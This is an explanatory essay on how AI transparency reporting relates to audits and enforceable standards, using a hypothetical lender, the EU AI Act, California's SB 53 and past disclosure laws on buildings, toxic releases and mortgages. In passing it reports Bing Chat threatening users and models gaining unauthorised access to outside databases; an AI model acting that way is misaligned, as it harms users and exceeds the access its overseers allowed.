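# From AI Transparency Reporting to Enforceable Standards: Disclosure, Comparison and Audit Access

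## What a report, an audit and a standard each require

AI transparency reporting means disclosing specified facts about an AI system in a document called a transparency report. These facts can include how the system's makers built it, how it performed in tests and what risks they found. The name comes from the internet industry. In 2010 Google began to report how often governments asked it to remove content or hand over information (more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions in the first report), and LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon did the same, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues recount in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). Those companies reported voluntarily, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since made reporting compulsory for large online platforms, for some hiring software and for the developers of the most advanced AI models. A disclosure regime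 is the set of rules that determine who must report what, to whom and when, and what the penalty is for failing to do so.

A duty to report does not restrict the conduct being reported, so a company can disclose that its system performs badly and still comply fully with the law. People in AI policy still debate whether reporting can develop into an enforceable standard, which is a requirement on conduct or performance that is precise enough to test and carries a legal penalty for breach. Some people favour starting with reports because a regulator can hardly limit what nobody has measured, but a good deal has to happen between a report and a limit.

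### One lender, three duties

A hypothetical lender uses a scoring model to decide loan applications. Of its 10,000 applicants in a year, 9,500 would repay and 500 would default. The model refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 would have defaulted and 700 would have repaid. It approves the other 9,000, of whom 200 default.

Under a duty to disclose, the lender must publish its model's error rates. It reports that the model wrongly refuses 7.4% of creditworthy applicants (700 of 9,500) and misses 40% of defaulters (200 of 500). The duty requires nothing more, so a wrongful-refusal rate of 20% would also have satisfied it.

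Under a duty to be audited, the lender must let an outsider check its published figure. The auditor takes the application records, runs the model again and recounts. If the recount gives 11% instead of the published 7.4%, the report was wrong. A matching recount would confirm the figure, but the audit doesn't determine whether 7.4% is tolerable.

Suppose the law sets a standard that requires wrongful refusals to stay below 5%. The lender is now in breach, even if its report is honest and the audit careful, and it must fix the model, stop using it or face the penalty. A legislature can impose a duty to report, to allow an audit or to meet a standard without imposing the others. For instance, a regulator could enforce the 5% limit through its own inspections, with no published report.

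"Audit" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count a formal review against standards or policies as an audit even when an organisation carries it out internally. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes independence part of the definition. Enforcement calls for the narrower sense, in which someone other than those responsible for the system checks whether a claim or a system meets stated criteria.

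*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two jobs that such a check can involve. Verification confirms a specific claim, as when the auditor repeats the count behind the lender's 7.4%. Evaluation measures or analyses the system itself, and might reveal something the lender never reported, such as a much higher error rate for applicants under 25. The auditor's access, which can range from a model's outputs alone to its internals and the company's files, limits how well either job can be done.

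Many existing AI audits are not audits in the narrower sense. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits that look at whole systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor, so much of the auditing it covered is closer to self-assessment. Over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role, and the criteria varied widely between audits.

### Voluntary standards and legal ones

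The term "enforceable standard" is awkward because the European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes thousands of such documents, on subjects from screw threads to the management of AI risk.

Some of these documents contain "shall" statements and others only "should" statements, but even a "shall" is not binding until a law, a contract or a company's own choice makes it so. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, explains in *Role of Standards* (2024) that a technical standard may also offer ways to measure a risk without setting the point at which it becomes unacceptable. Standards bodies hesitate to settle questions of value, and may not be equipped to. A company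 can therefore comply fully with such a standard and still take risks that the public would reject. Setting a limit and compelling companies to meet it requires separate legal requirements. For the lender, a technical standard might specify how to calculate the wrongful-refusal rate, but a legislature or a regulator would have to set the 5% figure.

Access to the text of standards is a smaller problem. NTIA calculated that reading all the standards that respondents to its consultation cited would have cost more than $1,700.

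The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines legal requirements with voluntary standards. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify a figure. European standards bodies are to provide the detail in harmonised standards, written at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the coming standard on accuracy to deal mostly with procedures for choosing, measuring and documenting metrics. Each company, and ultimately the enforcement agencies, would then have to decide what level of accuracy is acceptable.

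Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The accuracy duty for these uses starts on 2 December 2027, according to the annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A European version of the invented lender will then have a binding duty to be accurate enough and face fines of up to €15 million for breaching it, but there will be no numerical threshold for "enough".

### Rules about process and rules about performance

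*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule that a legislator could use to restrain the lender: rules that prescribe a technology, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that prescribe a planning process and leave the firm to work out the rest.

A technology rule might forbid the lender to use race as an input to its model. The usual objection, which Coglianese and Crum (2025) give in *Leashes, not guardrails*, is that a model can still learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with race, such as postcodes. A performance standard, like the 5% limit, avoids this problem because it applies to the outcome, whatever the method. A process standard would require the lender to identify how the model could go wrong, test for those failures, record the results and correct any problems it finds.

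Which kind of standard suits AI depends heavily on the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators could set minimum performance standards wherever they can measure human and AI performance objectively, as in reading medical scans. The minimum would probably start at human level and rise over time. Objective measurement is fairly practical for a scoring model with one narrow job, but not for a general-purpose model that writes code, gives medical advice and drafts contracts. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) rates performance standards as unlikely candidates for general-purpose models because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators to rely mainly on process rules, while accepting performance tests for narrow uses such as AI-assisted brakes. Process rules have a decent record elsewhere. Toxic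 air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan for preventing it, and foodborne illness fell after regulators made food companies adopt safety plans.

Under a process rule, the lender could assess, test and document everything and still refuse 700 people who would have repaid. But such a rule can be an enforceable standard if it is specific. If it requires a yearly test on at least 1,000 past applications, an inspector can prove that a lender skipped the test. It is much harder to prove that a lender failed to "manage risk responsibly".

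### Who gets to read the disclosure

The lender could publish its error rates or file them confidentially with a financial supervisor. Published rates reach applicants, journalists and rival lenders, any of whom may act on them. A confidential filing can include more detail, such as the exact weight the model gives each factor, which applicants could exploit and competitors could copy if it were public.

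*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, lists several drawbacks of openness, including exposed personal data, exposed security weaknesses and lost trade secrets. It still finds a strong case for public disclosure, because the press, civil society and academic researchers can then add their efforts to the government's. It also states that transparency alone will not repair a harm or prevent the next one.

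Public and private reporting channels already exist for the most advanced AI models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the system cards that companies publish about their models from the private periodic reports that newer rules in California, New York and the EU call for. Audit reports can be divided the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, its regulator.

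A third possible reader is the customer who buys the system. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. If the lender bought its scoring model from a software firm, the lender would receive those figures, but the provision does not require anyone to give them to the person whose loan the lender refused.

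### Two meanings of "benchmark"

AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a fixed set of tasks, such as a thousand mathematics problems, on which different models receive scores. "Model benchmark" is the clearer name for this. In regulation, benchmarking means measuring many regulated parties by the same method so that they can be compared. For example, a supervisor could benchmark forty lenders without a test set by collecting their wrongful-refusal rates, all calculated in the same way, and ranking them.

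The two kinds of benchmark can overlap. Since 2002 the US standards agency NIST has tested the accuracy of facial recognition software from private vendors, using common tests to compare them. According to NTIA, these tests also showed that differences in accuracy by race or gender were a common problem. But neither kind of benchmark includes a limit, so a league table of lenders can identify the worst one without showing that it has done anything unlawful.

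### The five links

The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the NTIA, describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access support independent evaluations, and these evaluations feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. An enforceable standard must also specify a common measure and a threshold.

| Link | In the lender's case | How it can fail |
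|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | The law obliges every lender to report its error rates. | A narrow legal definition lets a lender decide that its model falls outside the duty. |
| Common measure | All lenders calculate wrongful refusals in the same way. | Each lender picks the figure that flatters it, and nobody can compare the reports. |
| Verification | An outsider recounts the errors from the lender's records. | The auditor sees only the records that the lender chose to hand over. |
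| Threshold | Wrongful refusals must stay below 5%. | The law asks for an "appropriate" rate, and no authority can prove a breach. |
| Sanction | A lender above the limit pays a fine or must withdraw the model. | The fine costs less than fixing the model, or the regulator never brings a case. |

The common measure matters because, without one, a company can choose which true figure to report. The lender could say that its model is 91% accurate, since it decides correctly on 9,100 of 10,000 applicants (300 defaulters refused and 8,800 good borrowers approved). It could also say that 70% of the people it refuses would have repaid. Left to choose, it would presumably publish the first figure, even though approving every applicant without a model would be 95% accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a real example of the same problem, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma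 is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

The 7.4% average could also hide a difference between groups, such as a wrongful-refusal rate of 5% among 7,600 creditworthy applicants from one group and nearly 17% among 1,900 from another. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so somebody has to choose a method for estimating the 700. Two lenders with identical models would report different numbers if they used different methods.

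A threshold's effect depends on the measure it applies to. A lender that approved everybody would have no wrongful refusals and pass the 5% test, but it would also lend to all 500 defaulters. A limit on one kind of error therefore needs a limit on the other, or at least a regulator who watches both. How to trade off the two errors is a question of values, which statistical methods can't settle.

The early platform reports were weak on several of these points. Bommasani and colleagues found that the reports were hard to compare because platforms had wide discretion over what they measured and how, and that platforms rarely gave third parties enough access to validate the figures. After 2021, new voluntary reporting by the major platforms declined steeply, and X stopped updating its online Transparency Center.

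## The argument that mandatory reporting should come first

Voluntary platform reports were hard to compare and easy to abandon. A legislature can instead require reports, or go straight to limiting what companies do. The argument for starting with compulsory reports has four premises. Regulators know less about AI systems than the companies that build them. Standards written without that knowledge will be wrong or soon out of date. Reports supply evidence, along with some of the vocabulary, staff and legal leverage that a standard needs. Legislators or regulators can then use that evidence to set the standard.

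Most of the reasoning comes from three sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes no position on any particular bill. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, builds on the California report. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why the company backed reporting laws and why it now wants more. These sources are not fully independent of the industry. Anthropic would have to obey whatever rules follow, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic.

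### What regulators don't know

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the leading AI companies know the most about what their models can do and what risks they pose. They don't always share what they know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an AI search assistant announced by Microsoft in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other researchers couldn't learn from the episode.

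However, the California report concedes that developers cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology on their own. Even under a reporting duty, developers can't report facts that nobody has collected. The report therefore also recommends outside risk assessment and adverse event reporting, a system in which developers must, and users may, tell the government about harms after a model's release.

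More reporting could also leave a regulator worse off. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. An agency with two specialists and a stack of 400-page risk reports would probably rely on the companies' own summaries. The first premise is sound, but it supports hiring people who can read the reports as much as it supports requiring the reports.

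### Standards written too early

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Amodei connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. *Trust but Verify* describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies but acting late may leave society exposed.

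The rules that decide which models a law covers can quickly become outdated. Governments have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10^25. Developers then found that they could improve results by using more computation while a model was answering, and they needed less computation to train a model of a given ability. A safety limit tied to training computation could therefore fail to cover a model as capable as those it was meant to cover.

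Reporting laws use the same kind of threshold, so they go out of date too. Casper and colleagues reply that mistakes in reporting laws do less harm. A company accidentally covered by a registration rule fills in some unnecessary forms, whereas one accidentally covered by a ban loses a product. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems. But they argue that the same uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, such as reporting requirements.

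This is a good argument, but it supports more than self-reporting. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a power for courts to compare developers' safety records. A legislature that accepts their reasoning could require outside assessment from the first day instead of waiting for a few years of company reports.

### What reports can supply

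Suppose forty lenders like the one in the earlier example had to report their wrongful-refusal rates, calculated the same way. If thirty already stayed below 5%, the supervisor would know from the reports that a 5% limit was achievable and which ten lenders would struggle to meet it, instead of having to guess where to set the limit.

The California report similarly argues that knowing what advanced AI developers already do about safety helps a government judge whether it needs further rules and where to direct its limited enforcement resources. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53, the state's reporting law for the largest developers, as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

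Standard forms can also give companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus across bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, which all focus on safety frameworks that companies must follow and publish. Agreeing on a type of document is an early step towards agreeing on a measure.

The effect on staff is harder to demonstrate. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, suggests in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that a duty to disclose can prompt a firm to review its own conduct. A company that must describe its safety tests every year needs people to run them and keep the records, and those people would already be in place when a limit took effect.

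Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later persuade a jury to find against them. When reporting is voluntary, the safer legal choice is therefore to record little. Casper and colleagues argue that mandatory documentation removes this option and lets courts and the public judge how well each developer manages its risks.

A company can still weaken all of this by choosing what to measure. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites a finding that these frameworks vary substantially in scope. The paper also describes an "evidential inversion". In most machine learning research, people expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but the reverse is often true for claims about the safety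 of the most advanced models.

Partial measurement can even make things worse. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that hospitals that must disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. Similarly, an AI company that must publish whatever risk assessments it conducts has a reason to conduct fewer of them.

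The law could solve this by naming the tests, but its drafters would need to know what is worth measuring, which they were supposed to learn from the reports. The California report suggests a way around this problem in its advice on adverse events. It recommends starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, reviewing the submissions regularly, and widening the criteria as new risks appear. This qualifies the second premise, since someone has to make a few decisions with incomplete knowledge whichever kind of rule comes first.

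### Three gaps in data disclosure laws

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies behind laws that require developers to disclose what data they train on. Several of its authors, including Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho, also worked on the California report, so the criticism comes from people who want disclosure to succeed.

A law has a *specification gap* when the information it requires is not enough to serve its purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether any of it is under copyright. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book learns almost nothing from a "yes". She would need to submit the text and find out whether it was in the training data. Researchers call this membership access, and they found no current policy that requires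 it.

An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody makes sure that companies report, or that their reports are true. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general would probably have to use a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An honest disclosure might also lead to a copyright suit for far more than $2,500, so a developer could rationally say little and accept the penalty. The disclosures are also hard to check, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

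An *impact gap* remains when a disclosure is accurate but changes nobody's behaviour. Developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to this may find no alternative to buy. Companies can also nominally meet the disclosure duty by listing thousands of sources or by describing their data as "publicly available online content".

The specification and enforcement gaps are the more damaging ones for the argument that reporting should come first. A regulator drafting a standard can make good use of a report that consumers ignore, but has little use for one that omits the relevant facts or that nobody can trust.

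### Whether disclosure changes anything

Scholars debated mandated disclosure long before it was applied to AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen policies and concluded that such policies are frequently "ineffective or counterproductive", because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is for. They still think such policies are worth fixing. In their later article, Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle" that a disclosure policy has to complete. People must notice the information, understand it and change their choices because of it. The company must then notice those changes and respond by reducing the risk.

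The policy brief *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) sets out when mandatory reporting is likely to work. People must agree on how to measure the problem, users must be willing and able to act, and companies must be able to improve. It must also be acceptable for some people to be better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring labels showing its lead content because legislators would not accept leaving some communities more exposed.

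The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much harsher. "Disclosure does not work", they write in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), and nobody can fix it. They argue that each document overloads its readers and that the documents accumulate. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's improved mortgage form did well in experiments, but a real borrower receives it with about fifty others, in a stack that can exceed a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would drop failed mandates without necessarily replacing them. Where a problem does need regulating, they want policymakers to face that need directly.

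Orts replies that they overlook successes such as energy labels and company accounts. But he agrees that legislators often adopt disclosure as a political compromise without considering more effective rules.

The disagreement matters less for the precursor argument than it first appears, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosure to ordinary people choosing a loan or a medical treatment. A regulator's staff can read a hundred pages as part of their job. Companies may also change their behavior before anyone reads their disclosures, as some chemical firms did when they cut toxic pollution before any public reaction.

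But the consumer route looks especially weak for catastrophic AI risks. Market pressure would do little for someone harmed in an AI-assisted cyberattack, who may never have used the model. The California report points out that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. Reports on such risks are useful mainly if a government, a court or the company itself acts on them.

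### Reporting as a ceiling, and the cost of waiting

Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that companies would rather disclose than face other kinds of regulation, and disclosure laws sometimes pass unanimously. A legislature can pass one, announce that it has dealt with the problem and move on, which critics call "transparency washing". To avoid this, the California report recommends making the disclosures public and having a concrete plan for basing later decisions on them. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't bind the next legislature.

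Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national framework. It objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and sets no minimum for what companies promise. A developer could publish a framework that amounts to doing nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. SB 53 also does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. California can amend its law fairly easily, but Congress may take years to update a federal one, and if the federal law blocked stricter state rules, states could not require more in the meantime.

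Some in industry fear the opposite, that reporting will gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about what it consumes.

Anthropic's change of position is some evidence against the ceiling theory. Amodei describes reporting laws as a way to preserve options while the risks were unclear, and by June 2026 he had concluded that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He calls for mandatory testing and auditing of the most advanced models, modeled on aviation, with power to block or reverse a release. *Trust but Verify* likewise says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

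Amodei's essay only proposes a standard, however. Its leading example of the new evidence is the cybersecurity ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, rather than a pattern that officials found in compulsory reports. The essay therefore better supports the claim that the evidence has arrived than the claim that reporting laws produced it.

Timing is a more serious problem. *Trust but Verify* recounts that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had been hypothetical before. If a reporting law takes a year to pass, companies report for a year, an agency studies the results for another, and the resulting standard needs two more years to take effect, the whole process takes five years. Amodei notes that in only four years, models went from barely managing one sensible line of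 code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Taking these steps strictly one after another would produce a standard for models that nobody uses any more.

### The case for stopping at reports, or before them

Several people argue that binding standards are premature. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of catastrophe from future AI because there are no past data to calibrate them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

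Casper and colleagues collected these statements and compare them with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. They also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote one prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the argument, since a poorly targeted limit can burden companies without making anyone safer. However, the demand for evidence is hard to take seriously from someone who also opposes the means of collecting it.

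Another position is that reporting alone is enough. The California report contains arguments for this view but doesn't adopt it. If the public can see each developer's safety practices, careless developers will attract scrutiny and lawsuits, and companies may start a "race to the top". This could work reasonably well for a business choosing between AI suppliers. But the report assumes independent verification of the disclosures, which already goes beyond reporting. Disclosure is also least effective when the people harmed are not customers.

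### When the argument would hold

The case for reporting first is convincing for risks where a government can accept the harm that may occur while it learns from experience, provided that the law collects the data a later standard would need. For the lenders, that means wrongful refusals and missed defaults, calculated by a common method. For advanced AI models, it might mean results on named tests and incidents graded by severity. If the law lets each company describe its own approach instead, regulators won't learn from the reports where to set a threshold.

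Somebody outside the company must also be able to check the reports, and companies must lose more by hiding information than by disclosing it. Fung and colleagues treat substantial fines and rigorous enforcement as essential to any disclosure system, because companies have many reasons to minimise or distort what they reveal. They also warn of a "tyranny of outdated benchmarks" when nobody revises the measures. An agency therefore needs the money and staff to analyse the reports. It should also have a deadline to either propose a limit or explain why none is necessary, and the reporting law must not block stricter rules in the meantime.

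The case for reporting first fails if the harm during the waiting period would be intolerable. A supervisor can watch forty lenders for two years because applicants who were wrongly refused can be compensated later, but it can't wait until a model has helped someone build a biological weapon before setting a rule. For that kind of risk, a legislature would need at least an emergency power to stop releases, available from the day reporting begins, even if it had to set the first limit on incomplete evidence.

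## What happened in other fields that began with reporting

Legislatures in four other fields began with reporting long enough ago to see what followed. New York City's reports on energy use led to binding caps on emissions. American factories reported smaller releases of toxic chemicals after a 1986 law required them to disclose the figures, though people still dispute how much the law contributed. American mortgage data showed a racial gap in refusals that nobody could interpret without further records. British company statements on modern slavery have so far led to a bill that would require fuller statements.

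### Energy reports and emission caps in New York

Local Law 84 of 2009 required owners of large buildings in New York City to report their energy use every year. They enter the figures in Portfolio Manager, an online tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that reports every building's results in the same units. The law set no limit on energy use, so owners could comply just by reporting. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 97* (2019) then capped greenhouse gas emissions from many buildings of more than 25,000 square feet, starting in 2024.

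The cap, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a common unit for greenhouse gases) per square foot, varies with the building's use. Suppose a 500,000-square-foot office building uses 12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and 20 million kBtu (thousand British thermal units, a measure of heat) of natural gas in a year. The law sets the amount of emissions counted for each unit of energy.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
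|---|---|---|
| Emissions from electricity | 12,000,000 × 0.000288962 | 3,468 tonnes |
| Emissions from gas | 20,000,000 × 0.00005311 | 1,062 tonnes |
| Total emissions | 3,468 + 1,062 | 4,530 tonnes |
| Office cap, 2024 to 2029 | 500,000 × 0.00846 | 4,230 tonnes |
| Excess | 4,530 − 4,230 | 300 tonnes |
| Maximum yearly penalty | 300 × $268 | $80,400 |

A court or tribunal can set a lower penalty after considering factors such as the owner's good faith, finances and past compliance. As enacted, the law also let owners deduct carbon offsets equal to up to 10% of their cap. For this owner, that is 423 tonnes, so the owner could have bought 300 offsets and paid no fine.

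The office cap falls to 0.00453 tonnes per square foot from 2030, or 2,265 tonnes for this building. If its emissions stayed at 4,530 tonnes, the maximum penalty would rise to about $607,000 a year. The actual figure would differ somewhat, because the law requires new conversion factors for that period.

Owners have little to gain from hiding their figures. An owner who files no report owes 50 cents per square foot for each month of delay, according to the NYC Department of Buildings' *LL97 GHG Emissions Violations*. For this building that is $250,000 a month, over three times the yearly penalty for exceeding the cap. Knowingly filing a materially false report is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500,000 or up to 30 days in jail. California's law on training data, by contrast, creates an incentive to withhold information.

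The earlier reports clearly helped the council write the caps. Local Law 97 requires the Department of Buildings to convert Portfolio Manager's building-use categories into the groups that have their own caps. The council set separate caps for offices, shops, apartments and other uses, to five decimal places, which would have been guesswork without years of readings. It also let the owners of some buildings that were far over the cap in 2018 apply for a limit of 70% of that year's emissions.

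But the council's reason for wanting caps came from outside the reports. The same law commits the city to cutting total emissions by 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2050. Without those targets, a council with the same data might have kept collecting reports and set no caps.

Since 2019 the council has amended these provisions several times, mostly to ease them, but it has not changed the $268 rate. Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Additional time for certain covered buildings*, some buildings with rent-regulated flats have until 2026 to comply. A tribunal may now treat a building's financial hardship as evidence that its owner cannot pay. The NYC Department of Buildings also proposed mediated settlements and credits for owners who switch to electric equipment.

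The first certified reports, covering 2024, were due in May 2025. The property site Brick Underground forecast that about 11% of buildings would face fines in 2025, and that 80% probably would from 2030 unless they cut their emissions. If that was right, nearly nine in ten buildings could meet the first cap without doing anything, and the real test of enforcement will come in 2030. That will be 21 years after the reporting law, which is too slow for AI regulation.

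### How much of the fall in toxic releases was real

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American manufacturers to report annually how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, but the reporting law did not limit the releases. The EPA publishes the data as the Toxics Release Inventory.

Reported releases then fell substantially. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites a drop of 42%, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds, from 1988 over roughly the first decade. The decline has continued more slowly. The EPA (2024) reported that releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, and in 2025 the agency announced a further decrease for 2023.

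Some of the dispute is about the data. The EPA has repeatedly changed which chemicals and industries the inventory covers, and in 1995 it expanded the list from about 300 chemicals to more than 600. The 42% figure avoids that problem by counting only the original chemicals, but it can't correct for bad estimates. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution* warns that the inventory consists of companies' own estimates, which sometimes understate pollution dramatically, and that it omits whole industries. Reported releases fell by 171 million pounds, about 4%, between 2003 and 2004, and environmentalists quoted in The NewStandard's *Reduced Pollution Credited to Skewed Reporting* (2006) attributed the drop to weaker reporting rules.

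Even where the falls were real, disclosure may not have caused them. The Mackinac Center mostly credits higher productivity and better technology. The EPA found that metal mines contributed most to the overall decline in the decade to 2022 by disposing of less on land, while power plants drove the drop in air releases. Power plants had other reasons to emit less, including federal limits on mercury and the closure of coal-fired units. Manufacturers, the group Congress originally required to report, cut their releases by only 9% over the decade. Their output grew by 14%, so their releases per dollar of output fell by about a fifth, but ordinary technical progress could easily explain that.

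The reporting duty applied nationwide from the start, so researchers cannot settle the question by comparing factories that reported with similar ones that did not. Some chemical firms cut pollution before the public had reacted to any figures, so disclosure probably caused part of the early decline, but how much is unknown.

The inventory's first figures came out in 1989, while Congress was debating major changes to the Clean Air Act. National totals in the billions of pounds made it hard to argue that toxic air pollution was a small problem. The amended Act, passed in 1990, required the EPA to limit toxic air pollution from whole categories of plant, and the agency issued a series of such rules over the following decade.

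However, the EPA could not derive the limits from the inventory. Congress told the agency to base them on what the best-performing plants in each category already achieved. A plant's total releases in pounds don't show how cleanly it operates for its size, so the EPA had to collect more detailed data. These rules also make the inventory's record of the 1990s harder to interpret, because a factory that cut its emissions to meet a new limit would also have reported a fall in the inventory.

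### Mortgage data that raised a question it could not answer

In the 1970s community activists complained that American banks had marked out neighbourhoods where they would not lend, a practice called redlining. Congress responded with the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), which made banks report how many mortgages they granted in each area. According to *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), these figures were never much use for judging banks, because there was no standard to compare them with and no information about individual applicants. A bank that lent little in a Black neighbourhood could reply that few people there had applied.

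In 1989 Congress extended the reporting requirement to each applicant's race, sex and income, and to whether the lender had approved the loan. The first results, released in October 1991, showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. In Boston they refused high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white applicants.

Lenders objected that the HMDA data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value (Boston Fed, 2020). The Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, agreed. It told readers at the time that HMDA data alone "cannot prove or disprove" that lenders treated equally creditworthy people differently.

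To get the missing facts, Munnell and her colleagues, who worked there, contacted the 131 lenders in the Boston area that had received at least 25 mortgage applications in 1990. They asked for 38 further pieces of information on every Black and Hispanic applicant and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. Most of it came from application forms and credit reports. After removing refinancings, withdrawn applications and incomplete records, they had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black or Hispanic applicants. They analysed these with a logit regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes the chance of refusal when the others stay the same.

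Lenders refused 28% of the minority applicants in this sample and 10% of the white ones, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Minority applicants had weaker credit histories and heavier debts on average, which explained much of the gap. With finances, employment and neighbourhood held equal, the ratio fell to about 1.6 to 1. Minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants would have faced a refusal rate of 17% instead of 11%.

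The gap came from how lenders treated imperfect applications. Minority applicants with spotless records had a 97% chance of approval, but over 80% of borrowers had some blemish on their records, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook a blemish when the applicant was white.

The public data were a poor guide to lenders' decisions. Among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 40% of their income, lenders refused 38.8%. A model using only the original HMDA items predicted 16.2%, while the full model predicted 32.3%. The survey also exposed mistakes in the original reports, including 51 white applicants whom one suburban bank had recorded as Hispanic. It was fairly cheap. At the sixteen lenders that kept track, each file took about an hour and cost $30, which implies roughly $135,000 for the whole survey.

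A study like this can always miss a factor that lenders knew about and the economists did not. Munnell and colleagues replied that they had included every factor that lenders, underwriters and bank examiners called important. They also tested whether minority applicants simply went to stricter lenders, and found that this made almost no difference. Critics were not satisfied, and the Boston Fed responded three years later with *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*. The journal version by Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) still found that race played an important role.

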